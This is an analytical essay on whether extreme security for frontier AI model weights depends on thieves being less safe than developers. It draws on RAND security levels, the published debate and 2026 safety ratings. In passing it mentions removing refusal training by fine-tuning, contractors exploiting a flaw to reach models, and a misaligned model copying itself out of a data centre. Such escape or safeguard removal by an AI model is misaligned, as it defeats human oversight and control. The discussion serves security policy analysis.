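# How far the case for extreme AI model weight security depends on thieves being less safe than developers

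## Model weights, their possible thieves and the safety gap

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They determine nearly everything the model can do, and they are stored as ordinary but very large files. Anyone who copies those files and has enough computing hardware can run the model and train it further. Some analysts therefore argue that the developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day, should guard the weights against the world's best state spies. Others go further and want governments to run frontier development themselves or place it under their security services.

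The case for extreme security around model weights rests partly on the assumption that a thief would handle the model less safely than the organisation that trained it. Whether that assumption is true is a separate question from how much of the case would survive if it were false. Answering the second question requires knowing what a thief gets.

### What a thief gets, and what stays behind

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the standard work on the subject. It draws on interviews with some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report singles out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into a model. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and the engineering. A thief avoids these costs and pays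 only to run the model, which for that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor what its customers ask for and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's first author explains why both controls fail after a theft. Nobody monitors a copy on the thief's own machines, and the thief can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning also lets the thief adapt the model to new tasks.

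A thief who copies a model's weights does not get everything the developer has, most obviously its hardware. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a billion tokens cost about $5,000, which a small criminal group could pay if it could rent suitable machines. A state that wants to run a great many copies at once for AI research is limited by the number of chips it controls. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, that a country such as Russia could not sell access to a stolen model more cheaply than OpenAI does, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

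Stealing the weights also doesn't give a thief the training methods. Banerjee thinks weights reveal the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fill) and little else. He makes an exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, because a thief could ask it about trade secrets, though a commenter on the post doubted that current models are trained on such material. His other caveat seems more important, which is that an intruder skilled enough to reach the weights has probably taken many of the secrets as well.

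Nevo counts the expertise needed to run a stolen model as a minor obstacle, which is probably right, but running the model safely may take more expertise. The developer has test results, monitoring software and staff who have watched this particular model misbehave. The thief starts without these unless the same break-in took the results and software and somebody hired the staff.

How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants it for. When Rodriguez raised the objection that newer models soon overtake a stolen one, Nevo accepted that this matters for economic and strategic competition between countries, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. It matters much less for someone who wants to do harm, since a model that can help to do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears. Banerjee thinks models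 that the developer has not yet released have the greatest strategic value. In his hypothetical example, if an internal model made AI research five times faster, a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor.

### Distillation and stolen ideas

News reports often also use the word "theft" for distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, were warning of such campaigns by six China-based firms against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity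 Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack weights, because the attacker ends up with an imitation of the model. But the imitation is a new model, and the distiller chose its size, trained it and decided what safeguards to give it. Securing the weight files also doesn't stop anyone from distilling a model that the developer sells to the public.

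The other route is the theft of algorithmic ideas, the methods that make training work better. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's work on weights to these ideas and find them harder to contain. An idea can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so as a defence they mainly propose splitting up knowledge so that few people hold a whole insight. Whoever steals an idea must still pay for a training run. The comparison between thief and developer concerns weight theft, the only one of these routes that gives someone else exactly the same model.

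### Five attackers and five levels

RAND lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights, ranging from exploiting outdated software to bribery, doctored USB cables and armed break-ins. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

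| Level | Attackers it should stop | One measure RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
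| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

Insiders first count as a threat at SL3, and a calculation by Nevo shows why they worry security staff. If a chief executive is 98% sure of the honesty of each of 50 employees with full access to the weights, and their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The usual remedy is to let almost nobody read the weight files directly.

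The SL4 measure caps how fast data can leave, which works because frontier weights take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to transfer, which gives defenders time to notice. The cap is useless against someone stealing an algorithmic idea. At SL5, RAND calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4.

"Extreme security" means protection at or near SL5. RAND defines that level more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that someone could plausibly claim can do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, that parts of it still needed development, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. Its experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures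 would hold against everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed judgement rather than as tested safety ratings.

### Where the laboratories stand

The public estimates put most frontier developers around SL3. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) placed most of them at the end of SL2 and the beginning of SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

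In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that neither company was fully at SL3, as Gupta relates in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Gupta also describes an August risk report in which Anthropic conceded that its protections would not be enough against sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level. This admission deserves more weight than the anonymous assessments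 because a company has little reason to invent one.

The companies had not promised otherwise. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, in the version that AI Lab Watch examined, explicitly excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind only recommended something like SL4 for when humans are largely no longer involved in AI research.

The SL5 Task Force leads the main effort to bring developers' security up to SL5. It is a non-profit group founded in March 2025, and its technical track draws on about a hundred engineers and specialists from laboratories, government and data-centre firms. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than to adopt it now. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the parts that take years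 to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The draft puts development on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved code may run and where physical limits on bandwidth should keep the weights in even if every other defence fails. The imagined attacker has about 1,000 expert staff, several years and up to a billion dollars. Large questions remain open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can reliably screen incoming data for hidden attacks. There is a separate dispute over how much these measures would cost and how much they would slow development. The group expects that on the present course SL5 will arrive only after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project page of its host,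 the Institute for Security and Technology.

By December 2026, no theft of a closed frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed. RAND counts one earlier case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked permanently, and cites a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The incidents of 2026 did not go that far. According to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026), researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, but they did this as part of security testing.

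A few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, that nobody took weights, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. A developer can stop this kind of misuse by revoking access, but that wouldn't stop a thief who had copied the weights.

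The lack of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that model weights are safe. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the intruders spent about 14 months inside American government departments and large companies before anyone caught them.

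### Defining the safety gap

Suppose, then, that a theft succeeds. Let r_D be the probability that the developer causes a catastrophe with a given model, and r_T the probability that the thief causes one with the same model over the same period. The safety gap is the difference:

r_T − r_D

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 4% for the developer and 10% for the thief. The gap is then six percentage points. If the thief's probability is also 4%, the gap is zero, and if it is 3%, the gap is minus one point. "Catastrophe" here covers harm on a mass scale, intended or not, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

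Both probabilities assume that the party already has the weights. The chance of theft is a separate quantity, and a developer with terrible security may face a thief who is exactly as careful as the developer. The gap also differs between thieves. A terrorist group may have a high r_T because it wants to do harm, while a ministry may have one because it lacks the tools to control the model. Thiergart and Banerjee both consider a case in which the thief is a misaligned model that copies itself out of the data centre, where r_T applies to a model that nobody controls.

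The safety gap is different from a lead, which is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability, though people easily confuse the two. A laboratory can be a year ahead and still be more reckless than its slower pursuer. Theft can shorten a lead overnight, but that doesn't show whether the developer or the thief would handle the model more safely.

Political values are a separate consideration. Someone may want a democracy rather than a dictatorship to hold the most powerful AI systems, while believing that both would run the same risk of an accident. That preference concerns what the holder does with a model that works as intended. It may be an excellent reason to prevent theft, but it should not be counted in r_T. Lasting authoritarian rule therefore counts here under political values, even though many people would call it a catastrophe.

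Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) use the term "safety gap" differently in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI. They define it as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it in two families of openly published models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, and found that it widens as models grow. Their gap compares two states of one model, whereas r_T − r_D compares two holders. The two measures are connected because a thief gains more help with dangerous tasks by stripping the safeguards from a large model than from a small one. But developers also run models without safeguards. Anthropic itself authorised turning off the biological filters for the contractor chats in The Next Web's headline. If both the thief and the developer run the model without safeguards, FAR.AI's gap can be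 wide while the difference between r_T and r_D is small.

Security can still reduce risk when the safety gap, r_T − r_D, is zero. After most thefts the developer still has its copy, so two actors run the model and either may cause a catastrophe. In this added-holder case, even a thief as careful as the developer adds risk. In the who-leads case, one actor ends up ahead and its practice decides the outcome. Theft then affects risk by changing who leads, so an equally careful replacement leaves the risk unchanged. Arguments for extreme security and for government-secured projects draw on both cases, often without making clear which one applies. We should therefore ask which of each argument's conclusions change if r_T − r_D is zero or negative.

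## Where the arguments for extreme security assume a safety gap

Few advocates of extreme security set out their case step by step, and they give different reasons for it. Most of what they write still fits one argument:

1. The model will be dangerous, in the sense that whoever holds its weights could cause a catastrophe, on purpose or by accident.
2. A capable state will try to steal the weights, and ordinary commercial security will not stop it.
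3. **The thief will handle the model worse than the developer would (the premise examined here).**
4. Extreme security would prevent the theft.
5. Preventing the theft avoids more harm than the security costs.

The conclusion is that the developer should adopt extreme security, with government help where it cannot manage alone.

Premise 3 is the claim that there is a safety gap, meaning that r_T is greater than r_D. Premise 5 relies on this claim because the harm from a theft depends on what the thief does with the model. In the who-leads case it relies on the gap entirely, since without one even cheap security isn't worth its cost on safety grounds. In the added-holder case, it is enough that r_T is above zero, so an argument limited to that case doesn't need premise 3.

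A thief may handle a model worse than its developer would, either by carelessly skipping tests and losing control of it or by deliberately using it to hurt people. Many authors also object that theft would give power to the wrong country, a political objection that r_T doesn't cover. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a hostile group may be more careful with a model than a friendly government is.

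### The main texts

The oldest of the main texts is *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a 2022 forum essay by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim. At the time, Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim worked on AI governance. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) reprints part of a 2023 interview with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

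Ladish gave a talk in 2024 called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. That year, Nevo also discussed RAND's findings in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Lock Down the Labs" as a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the race to superhuman AI. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote *Why Security Comes First* shortly before the second Trump administration took office.

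| Text | Conclusion | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish and Heim | Developers of highly capable AI, and their suppliers, need an extraordinary security effort | Stated, as carelessness |
| Karnofsky, in 80,000 Hours | Governments should set minimum security rules, and arguably treat models as top secret | Stated, as a difference in values |
| Ladish | Developers need SL5, probably through a public-private partnership | Stated, with an argument for it |
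| Nevo, in Rodriguez and Harris | The more capable the model, the more its weights need protection | Implied, as hostility |
| Aschenbrenner | Weights and algorithmic secrets need protection against the strongest states, which only governments can provide | Stated, but secondary to national power |
| Brundage | Security is the highest priority in AI policy | Hinted at, and mostly unnecessary |
| RAND and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Each level of protection takes certain measures; the reader decides which level is worth it | Unnecessary |

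### The other four premises

Most of these authors expected the danger in premise 1 to come from future models. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4 would help China little, but he worried about the theft of later models that could automate AI research. Ladish suspected states had already stolen some weights, but thought the models of the time were too weak for that to be a disaster.

Premise 2 depends on what governments believe. Ladish and Heim point out that a state will spy on the developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that AGI is strategically important. Aschenbrenner took some comfort that the Chinese leadership had probably not yet grasped what AGI would mean, which left the laboratories a little time.

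Premise 4 attracts more doubt. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the greatest computer security effort in history might only raise the price of theft to a billion dollars, which a state would happily pay. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage describes people who think nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this a reasonable view, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, but he thinks model weights in particular are worth defending.

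Karnofsky replied to Wiblin that security doesn't have to be perfect. People often botch difficult operations. A theft that takes extra months may yield a model that the developer has already surpassed, and a thief who might get caught has to consider punishment. Nevo similarly told his interviewer, Rodriguez, that security can be improved even though perfect security doesn't exist. So premise 4 should say that extreme security would make theft less likely or slower.

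This weaker claim is sensible, but it depends on premise 3 again. A few months' delay is valuable if the developer should stay ahead, and on safety grounds it should stay ahead only if it is more careful than the thief. Against a group that wants a biological weapon, delay only postpones the attack unless somebody uses the time to prepare defences.

The arguments for extreme security contain little arithmetic on premise 5. Aschenbrenner comes closest, arguing that American AI research would be better off at 90% of its speed with its lead intact than at full speed with everything stolen. This comparison assumes that rivals would steal everything without the security measures and nothing with them. He also measures the benefit in national advantage, so even if he is right, the comparison doesn't show that a theft would make a catastrophe more likely.

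### Careless thieves

Ladish and Heim include premise 3 in their summary. They expect better security to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), partly by making it harder for "incautious or uncooperative actors" to develop AGI. They argue at some length that states will want to steal, for military use, for economic gain or out of fear that a rival will reach AGI first. They also show that such thefts are feasible, citing cases that range from the Pegasus phone spyware to a break-in at the chip-maker Nvidia that teenagers may have carried out. But they give no comparable argument that thieves will be incautious, seemingly because they thought it obvious.

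Ladish supplied an argument two years later. He notes that developers' plans for handling very capable models require a lot of caution from whoever runs them. OpenAI, for example, planned at the time to have human-level AI systems research alignment, that is, how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The same systems could just as well research how to make AI more capable. Ladish thinks someone who felt enough pressure to steal a model would be more likely to race ahead than to follow the developer's safety plans, because of a "selection effect" among the kind of actors who are willing to steal.

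The point about pressure seems right to me as far as it goes. A state or company that is falling behind has reason both to steal and to hurry, so theft and haste may well go together.

But developers feel pressure too, and they are also selected, since the organisations at the frontier are those most willing to push towards more capable models. Selection among thieves suggests that they are less careful than average, but premise 3 requires them to be less careful than the developer.

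Willingness to steal is weaker evidence of carelessness, at least for states. Governments routinely spy on each other, and RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If nearly every major power would take a rival's model given the chance, the theft is little evidence of how carefully that power would run it. The spies would also probably hand the weights to other people to operate. Theft is stronger evidence about companies and private groups, for whom it is simply a crime.

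In the scenario that worries Aschenbrenner most, China steals a model that can automate AI research just before an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. China might then race ahead and skip "all the safety precautions any responsible US AGI effort would hope to take".

Aschenbrenner's argument compares what China might do with what an American project would hope to do. He expects China to rush because even a few months' lead could bring a decisive military advantage, but this gives the United States just as much reason to rush, and he accepts that it would have to race too. By his own account, both sides would cut corners after a theft, which closes much of the safety gap between them. The remaining support for a gap is his remark that China might lack some of the caution that slows Americans down, part of which he considers unreasonable. The chapter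 gives no evidence about how Chinese laboratories or officials treat safety.

Karnofsky describes how theft could make a model less safe whatever the thief's character. A thief can retrain the model for their own purposes, which could wreck the developer's alignment work, even by accident if the thief means well. Developers retrain their models too, but they know how they trained them originally. The risk from retraining is therefore probably a better reason than the willingness to steal for expecting thieves to be less safe than developers.

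### Hostile thieves

For thieves who want to cause a catastrophe, premise 3 is close to true by definition. Nevo tells Rodriguez that he worries about terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchist hacker groups. He recalls that less than a month after GPT-4's launch, somebody published ChaosGPT, a program built on the model with the goal of destroying humanity. It didn't get far, and its maker may have been joking. Nevo is most concerned about biological weapons, though he concedes that his background in biosecurity may bias him.

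Karnofsky makes a broader argument, telling 80,000 Hours that almost every story he can tell of a good future includes the line that "no evil person steals the AI weights". He wants people with good values to control more of the more powerful systems, and he fears state actors "who may have very bad values". He thinks this holds whichever danger someone worries about, including misalignment and misuse. But bad values mainly affect the risk of misuse. They matter less for misalignment, because even a ruthless government has strong reasons to keep its own AI under control, and people with good intentions can still lose control of theirs.

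Another difficulty is that hostile use mostly supports a level of security below extreme. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, so SL3 should stop them. Aschenbrenner reads Google DeepMind's 0-to-4 scale similarly, equating about 1.5 with defence against well-resourced terrorists, 3 with defence against states like North Korea, and 4 with having even a chance against priority efforts by the most capable states.

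The last step up to SL5 therefore adds protection only against the most determined operations by the strongest states, and none of these authors argues that those states want mass death for its own sake. A great power might still use a stolen model to build new weapons and use them in a war, which would count towards r_T. But the developer's own government could do the same with the original, and the texts don't compare the two risks. The risk of hostile use would also be a reason for SL5 if a strong state were likely to pass the weights on or lose them to a second thief. That is plausible, but it is an extra premise that these authors don't develop.

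### The wrong country

Aschenbrenner's main concern is national power. He wants to preserve "the free world against the authoritarian states", and he expects AI secrets to decide the outcome of a future world war. He asks readers to imagine the Nazis with an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The danger in that example is that an enemy has working bombs, however safely it handles them.

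Aschenbrenner's other wartime example is similar. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, but Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, made a faulty measurement of graphite and had no published result to correct it. The German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. The story is a good argument for keeping secrets from an enemy, and it would be even if German physicists had been more careful with reactors than Fermi was.

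Karnofsky's appeal to values also partly assumes a safety gap. He hopes that people with good values will use powerful AI to enforce law and order, which is a view about who should hold power as well as about who would cause a disaster.

Premise 3 may get so little scrutiny partly because different camps can support security without it. In another interview that 80,000 Hours collected, Wiblin suggested to Tantum Collins, an AI policy specialist, that a broad coalition could form around very high security for frontier models, since people in national security don't want dangerous technology to reach terrorists or adversaries, and people worried about extinction have their own reasons. Collins agreed. The members of such a coalition don't need a shared reason until they have to decide how much security to require. A member who mainly fears terrorists might settle for SL3, while one who fears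 Chinese power would not, regardless of what either thought of Chinese safety standards.

### Keeping the conclusion without the premise

Brundage's argument depends least on premise 3. He defines security as resistance to theft and tampering, and safety as the absence of accidents, and he considers security more urgent. He hints at a safety gap when he mentions "random bad actors" and abuse by whoever is good at hacking, but most of his reasoning does not depend on one.

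Part of the case for extreme security concerns timing. A reasonably safe model can help researchers make the next one safer, so safety work may speed up as AI improves. But secure chips, data centres and staff clearances take longer to arrange than the time between model generations. This is a reason to start on security early only if extreme security is worth having on other grounds.

Brundage also argues that companies have too little incentive to protect their models. A company with lax security may never discover a theft, the public may never hear of it, and most of the damage falls on other people. A company that spends heavily on security may lose ground to its competitors. RAND found a similar rationale behind security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, whose overseers believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. This argument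 depends only on theft harming outsiders, as it does in the added-holder case.

Brundage's most interesting argument is that nobody can govern a technology that "won't sit in one place", because officials can't insist on good safety practices if they don't know who holds the model. This argument assumes that a safety gap could open later. Oversight is useful if it makes the known developer safer, which lowers r_D but leaves the unknown thief's r_T unchanged. If oversight achieved nothing, knowing where the weights were would help little. Brundage can fairly reply that the option of oversight is worth keeping before anyone knows how well it will work, and that is a good reason for security even if r_T and r_D start out equal.

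Ladish and Heim's second argument, that better security would reduce the competitive pressure on developers, also survives. Aschenbrenner, who makes more of this argument, thinks a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety. The developer could spend an extra six months on alignment during the intelligence explosion, or use its systems for defence after someone invents a new weapon. A lead of one or two months leaves no room for either.

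On this view, theft makes the developer itself more likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a developer with a long lead has a 4% chance of causing one, and that a theft makes it hurry, which raises the chance to 7%. Preventing the theft then avoids three percentage points of risk from the developer alone, however careful the thief is. Aschenbrenner could therefore keep his conclusion without his claim about Chinese carelessness, but he would need to assume that a developer with a comfortable lead would use it to improve safety, which is also open to dispute.

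He also wants developers to test powerful models on isolated machines so that a misaligned one can't escape. If one did escape, the "thief" would be a model that nobody controls, and premise 3 is hard to deny in that case.

Nevo's argument doesn't need thieves to be less safe than developers. Even if the developer were reckless, a terrorist group with the same model would add to the danger, so his argument only requires r_T to be above zero. Karnofsky relies more on the comparison. Without it, he could still object to "just anyone" running a powerful system and argue that a future regime for monitoring AI would have to punish theft as well as dangerous training. But his wish to see particular people control more of the powerful systems depends on their being better than the alternative. His modest proposal, minimum security rules for frontier developers, is easier to defend without the comparison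 than top-secret treatment, which costs more and so has to prevent more harm.

The argument in Ladish's talk depends most on the safety gap. He concludes that developers need SL5 because the top states will probably make them priority targets, and he relies on the selection effect to explain what those states would do wrong. Without that effect, he could still point to misuse, and his research group did remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. But misuse is a weaker reason for SL5, because the most likely abusers are attackers whom SL3 or SL4 should stop.

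### RAND's conditional answer

Several of these authors rely on RAND for what protection requires. Ladish praised the interim version of its 2024 report, Aschenbrenner calls the full report the best public resource, and Brundage recommends it. Yet RAND doesn't recommend SL5 for any particular model. It says that the security levels do not "imply what security outcomes are required" and only help to match measures with likely results. It excludes models whose weights nobody considers critical, and it thinks that decisions to publish a model's weights should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access.

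RAND writes of "malicious actors" and "misuse", so it has a hostile thief in mind, but its account of what stops each class of attacker would be the same if no thief meant any harm. Its interviewees also disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worthwhile. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

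Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more explicit in their 2026 report on algorithmic ideas. They call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and ask what an organisation would probably need to do if it wanted to protect a given idea against a given class of attacker. They decline to judge whether the protection is worth the trade-offs. They also call it "highly contested" whether the spread of ideas that improve AI's general capabilities is good or bad for society.

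Someone who steals weights gets a finished model, while someone who steals ideas only gets help building one, so that uncertainty doesn't fully carry over. But anyone who argues that developers must reach SL5 on RAND's scale still has to get premise 3, or a substitute for it, from somewhere other than the scale.

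## How large the gap is for each kind of thief

Nobody can measure r_T or r_D directly, because there has been no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model and no holder has yet caused a catastrophe with one. The indirect evidence covers what thieves want, how developers in different countries treat safety, how their models behave in tests, and what has gone wrong so far. This evidence is much stronger for some kinds of thief than for others.

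| Thief | Level that should stop it | Likely safety gap | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists and criminals | SL3 | Large for terrorists, smaller for criminals | Motive |
| Insiders who would publish the weights | SL3 | Large | Anyone could then run the model |
| Weaker states | SL4 at most | Probably positive | Inexperience, possible resale |
| Most capable states | SL4 for standard operations, SL5 for top-priority ones | Disputed | Ratings and tests of Chinese developers |
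| Allied states | Depends on the ally's skill | Small, possibly negative | Very little |

### Terrorists and criminals

A developer may cause a catastrophe by accident, or by serving a customer who misuses the model, but it almost never wants to cause one. A terrorist group that wants mass deaths can have the same accidents and also has a motive to cause a catastrophe deliberately. If a model gives such a group a 10% chance of carrying out a biological attack that it couldn't manage without it, then r_T is at least 10%, and a developer would have to be extremely careless to pose as high a risk.

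The case is weaker for criminals. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, they already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires. But most criminals want money, and extortion only works on victims who can still pay. Criminals raise r_T mainly by launching attacks that spread further than they planned or by selling the weights to someone more dangerous.

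How much a theft adds also depends on what these groups can download for free. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, examined a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), this was probably the most capable such model when it was released in June. It roughly matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in cyber ability. Banerjee therefore doubts that stolen frontier weights are worth much to a buyer if open models are only a couple of months behind.

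But a few months can matter a great deal for the most dangerous skills. One of CAISI's benchmarks asks models to build attacks on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but never gained full control of the target in 41 tries. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the best American models did so 20 times on average. So a gang that stole the best American model in the summer of 2026 would have gained capabilities that no free model offered.

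### Insiders who would publish the weights

If an employee posts the weights online, r_T becomes the chance that at least one of the groups that download the model causes a catastrophe. If 200 groups download it and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The employee's own intentions hardly affect this risk, and the person most likely to post the weights may sincerely believe that everyone should have access to AI.

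Publication also gives the model to people who defend networks, and companies such as Z.ai choose to publish strong models, so far without a catastrophe. But those models were well behind the frontier in offensive cyber skills, and nobody can take back a file once thousands of people have copied it. Banerjee thinks states would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, because the theft would become known and harm them diplomatically. A developer could prove the model was its own if it had trained it beforehand to respond to a secret passphrase.

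The safety gap between thieves and developers is clearest for terrorists and leakers. SL3 should stop both, so this gap is a reason to finish implementing SL3, which OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly not fully done.

RAND matched attackers to security levels in 2024, and AI may make that matching outdated. The International AI Safety Report notes that in 2025 an AI agent placed among the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition. If such agents let ordinary criminals attack like a state, stopping terrorists might require SL4. Banerjee raises this possibility and considers it very unlikely. Even if he is wrong, the possibility mainly supports SL4, because SL5 would be necessary only if terrorists could match the best efforts of the best state hackers.

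### Weaker states

A state with capable hackers but no frontier AI industry, such as North Korea, has rulers who want to survive. Other governments can retaliate against it, and an engineered disease would reach its own population. These are reasons to expect a lower r_T than for terrorists.

Inexperience tends to make a state thief less safe than the developer. The state may employ nobody who has seen a frontier model misbehave, and its leaders may not know which questions to ask before connecting one to something important. But its shortage of chips makes an accident during large-scale AI research less likely.

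A state that can't make full use of the weights has a reason to sell them. Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay over $100 million, though he expects only countries racing towards AGI to be interested, and he isn't sure the weights would be worth that much. After a sale, r_T would also depend on the buyer. The gap is probably positive overall, but this is based on general reasoning about governments, not measurement.

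### What SL5 adds over SL4

RAND describes its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum rather than separate groups. The same ministry could mount both the standard operations that SL4 should stop and the top-priority ones that require SL5.

If SL4 works as intended, moving to SL5 gives a developer almost no extra protection against terrorists, leakers or weaker states, though a developer who doubts that SL4 works might still want SL5 as a margin for error. Otherwise, how much SL5 reduces risk depends on what a handful of governments would do with a stolen model. For an American company, the government that matters most in this debate is China's, and the available evidence is mostly about Chinese companies.

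### Chinese and American developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares the safety practices of nine AI developers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, ranging from safety benchmarks to whistleblowing policies. Seven independent experts then graded each company on the American scale, from F (0) to A (4.0).

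| Company | Country | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F |
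| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. But the American scores span two letter grades, and xAI scores below Z.ai and Alibaba. By this measure, a thief with Z.ai's habits would handle a model worse than Anthropic does and slightly better than xAI does. In existential safety, the category closest to r_T and r_D, the leaders got only a D and the Chinese companies an F. The reviewers called even the constructive attempts in this category "entirely inadequate".

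Ten of the 37 indicators behind each grade concern information sharing, including whether the company took part in the institute's own survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer. A company that tested its models thoroughly and told nobody would do badly. On the other hand, the institute thinks the grades of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the rules they operate under rather than their own efforts. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, reviewers had already commended Chinese practices that the law requires, such as labelling AI content and reporting incidents.

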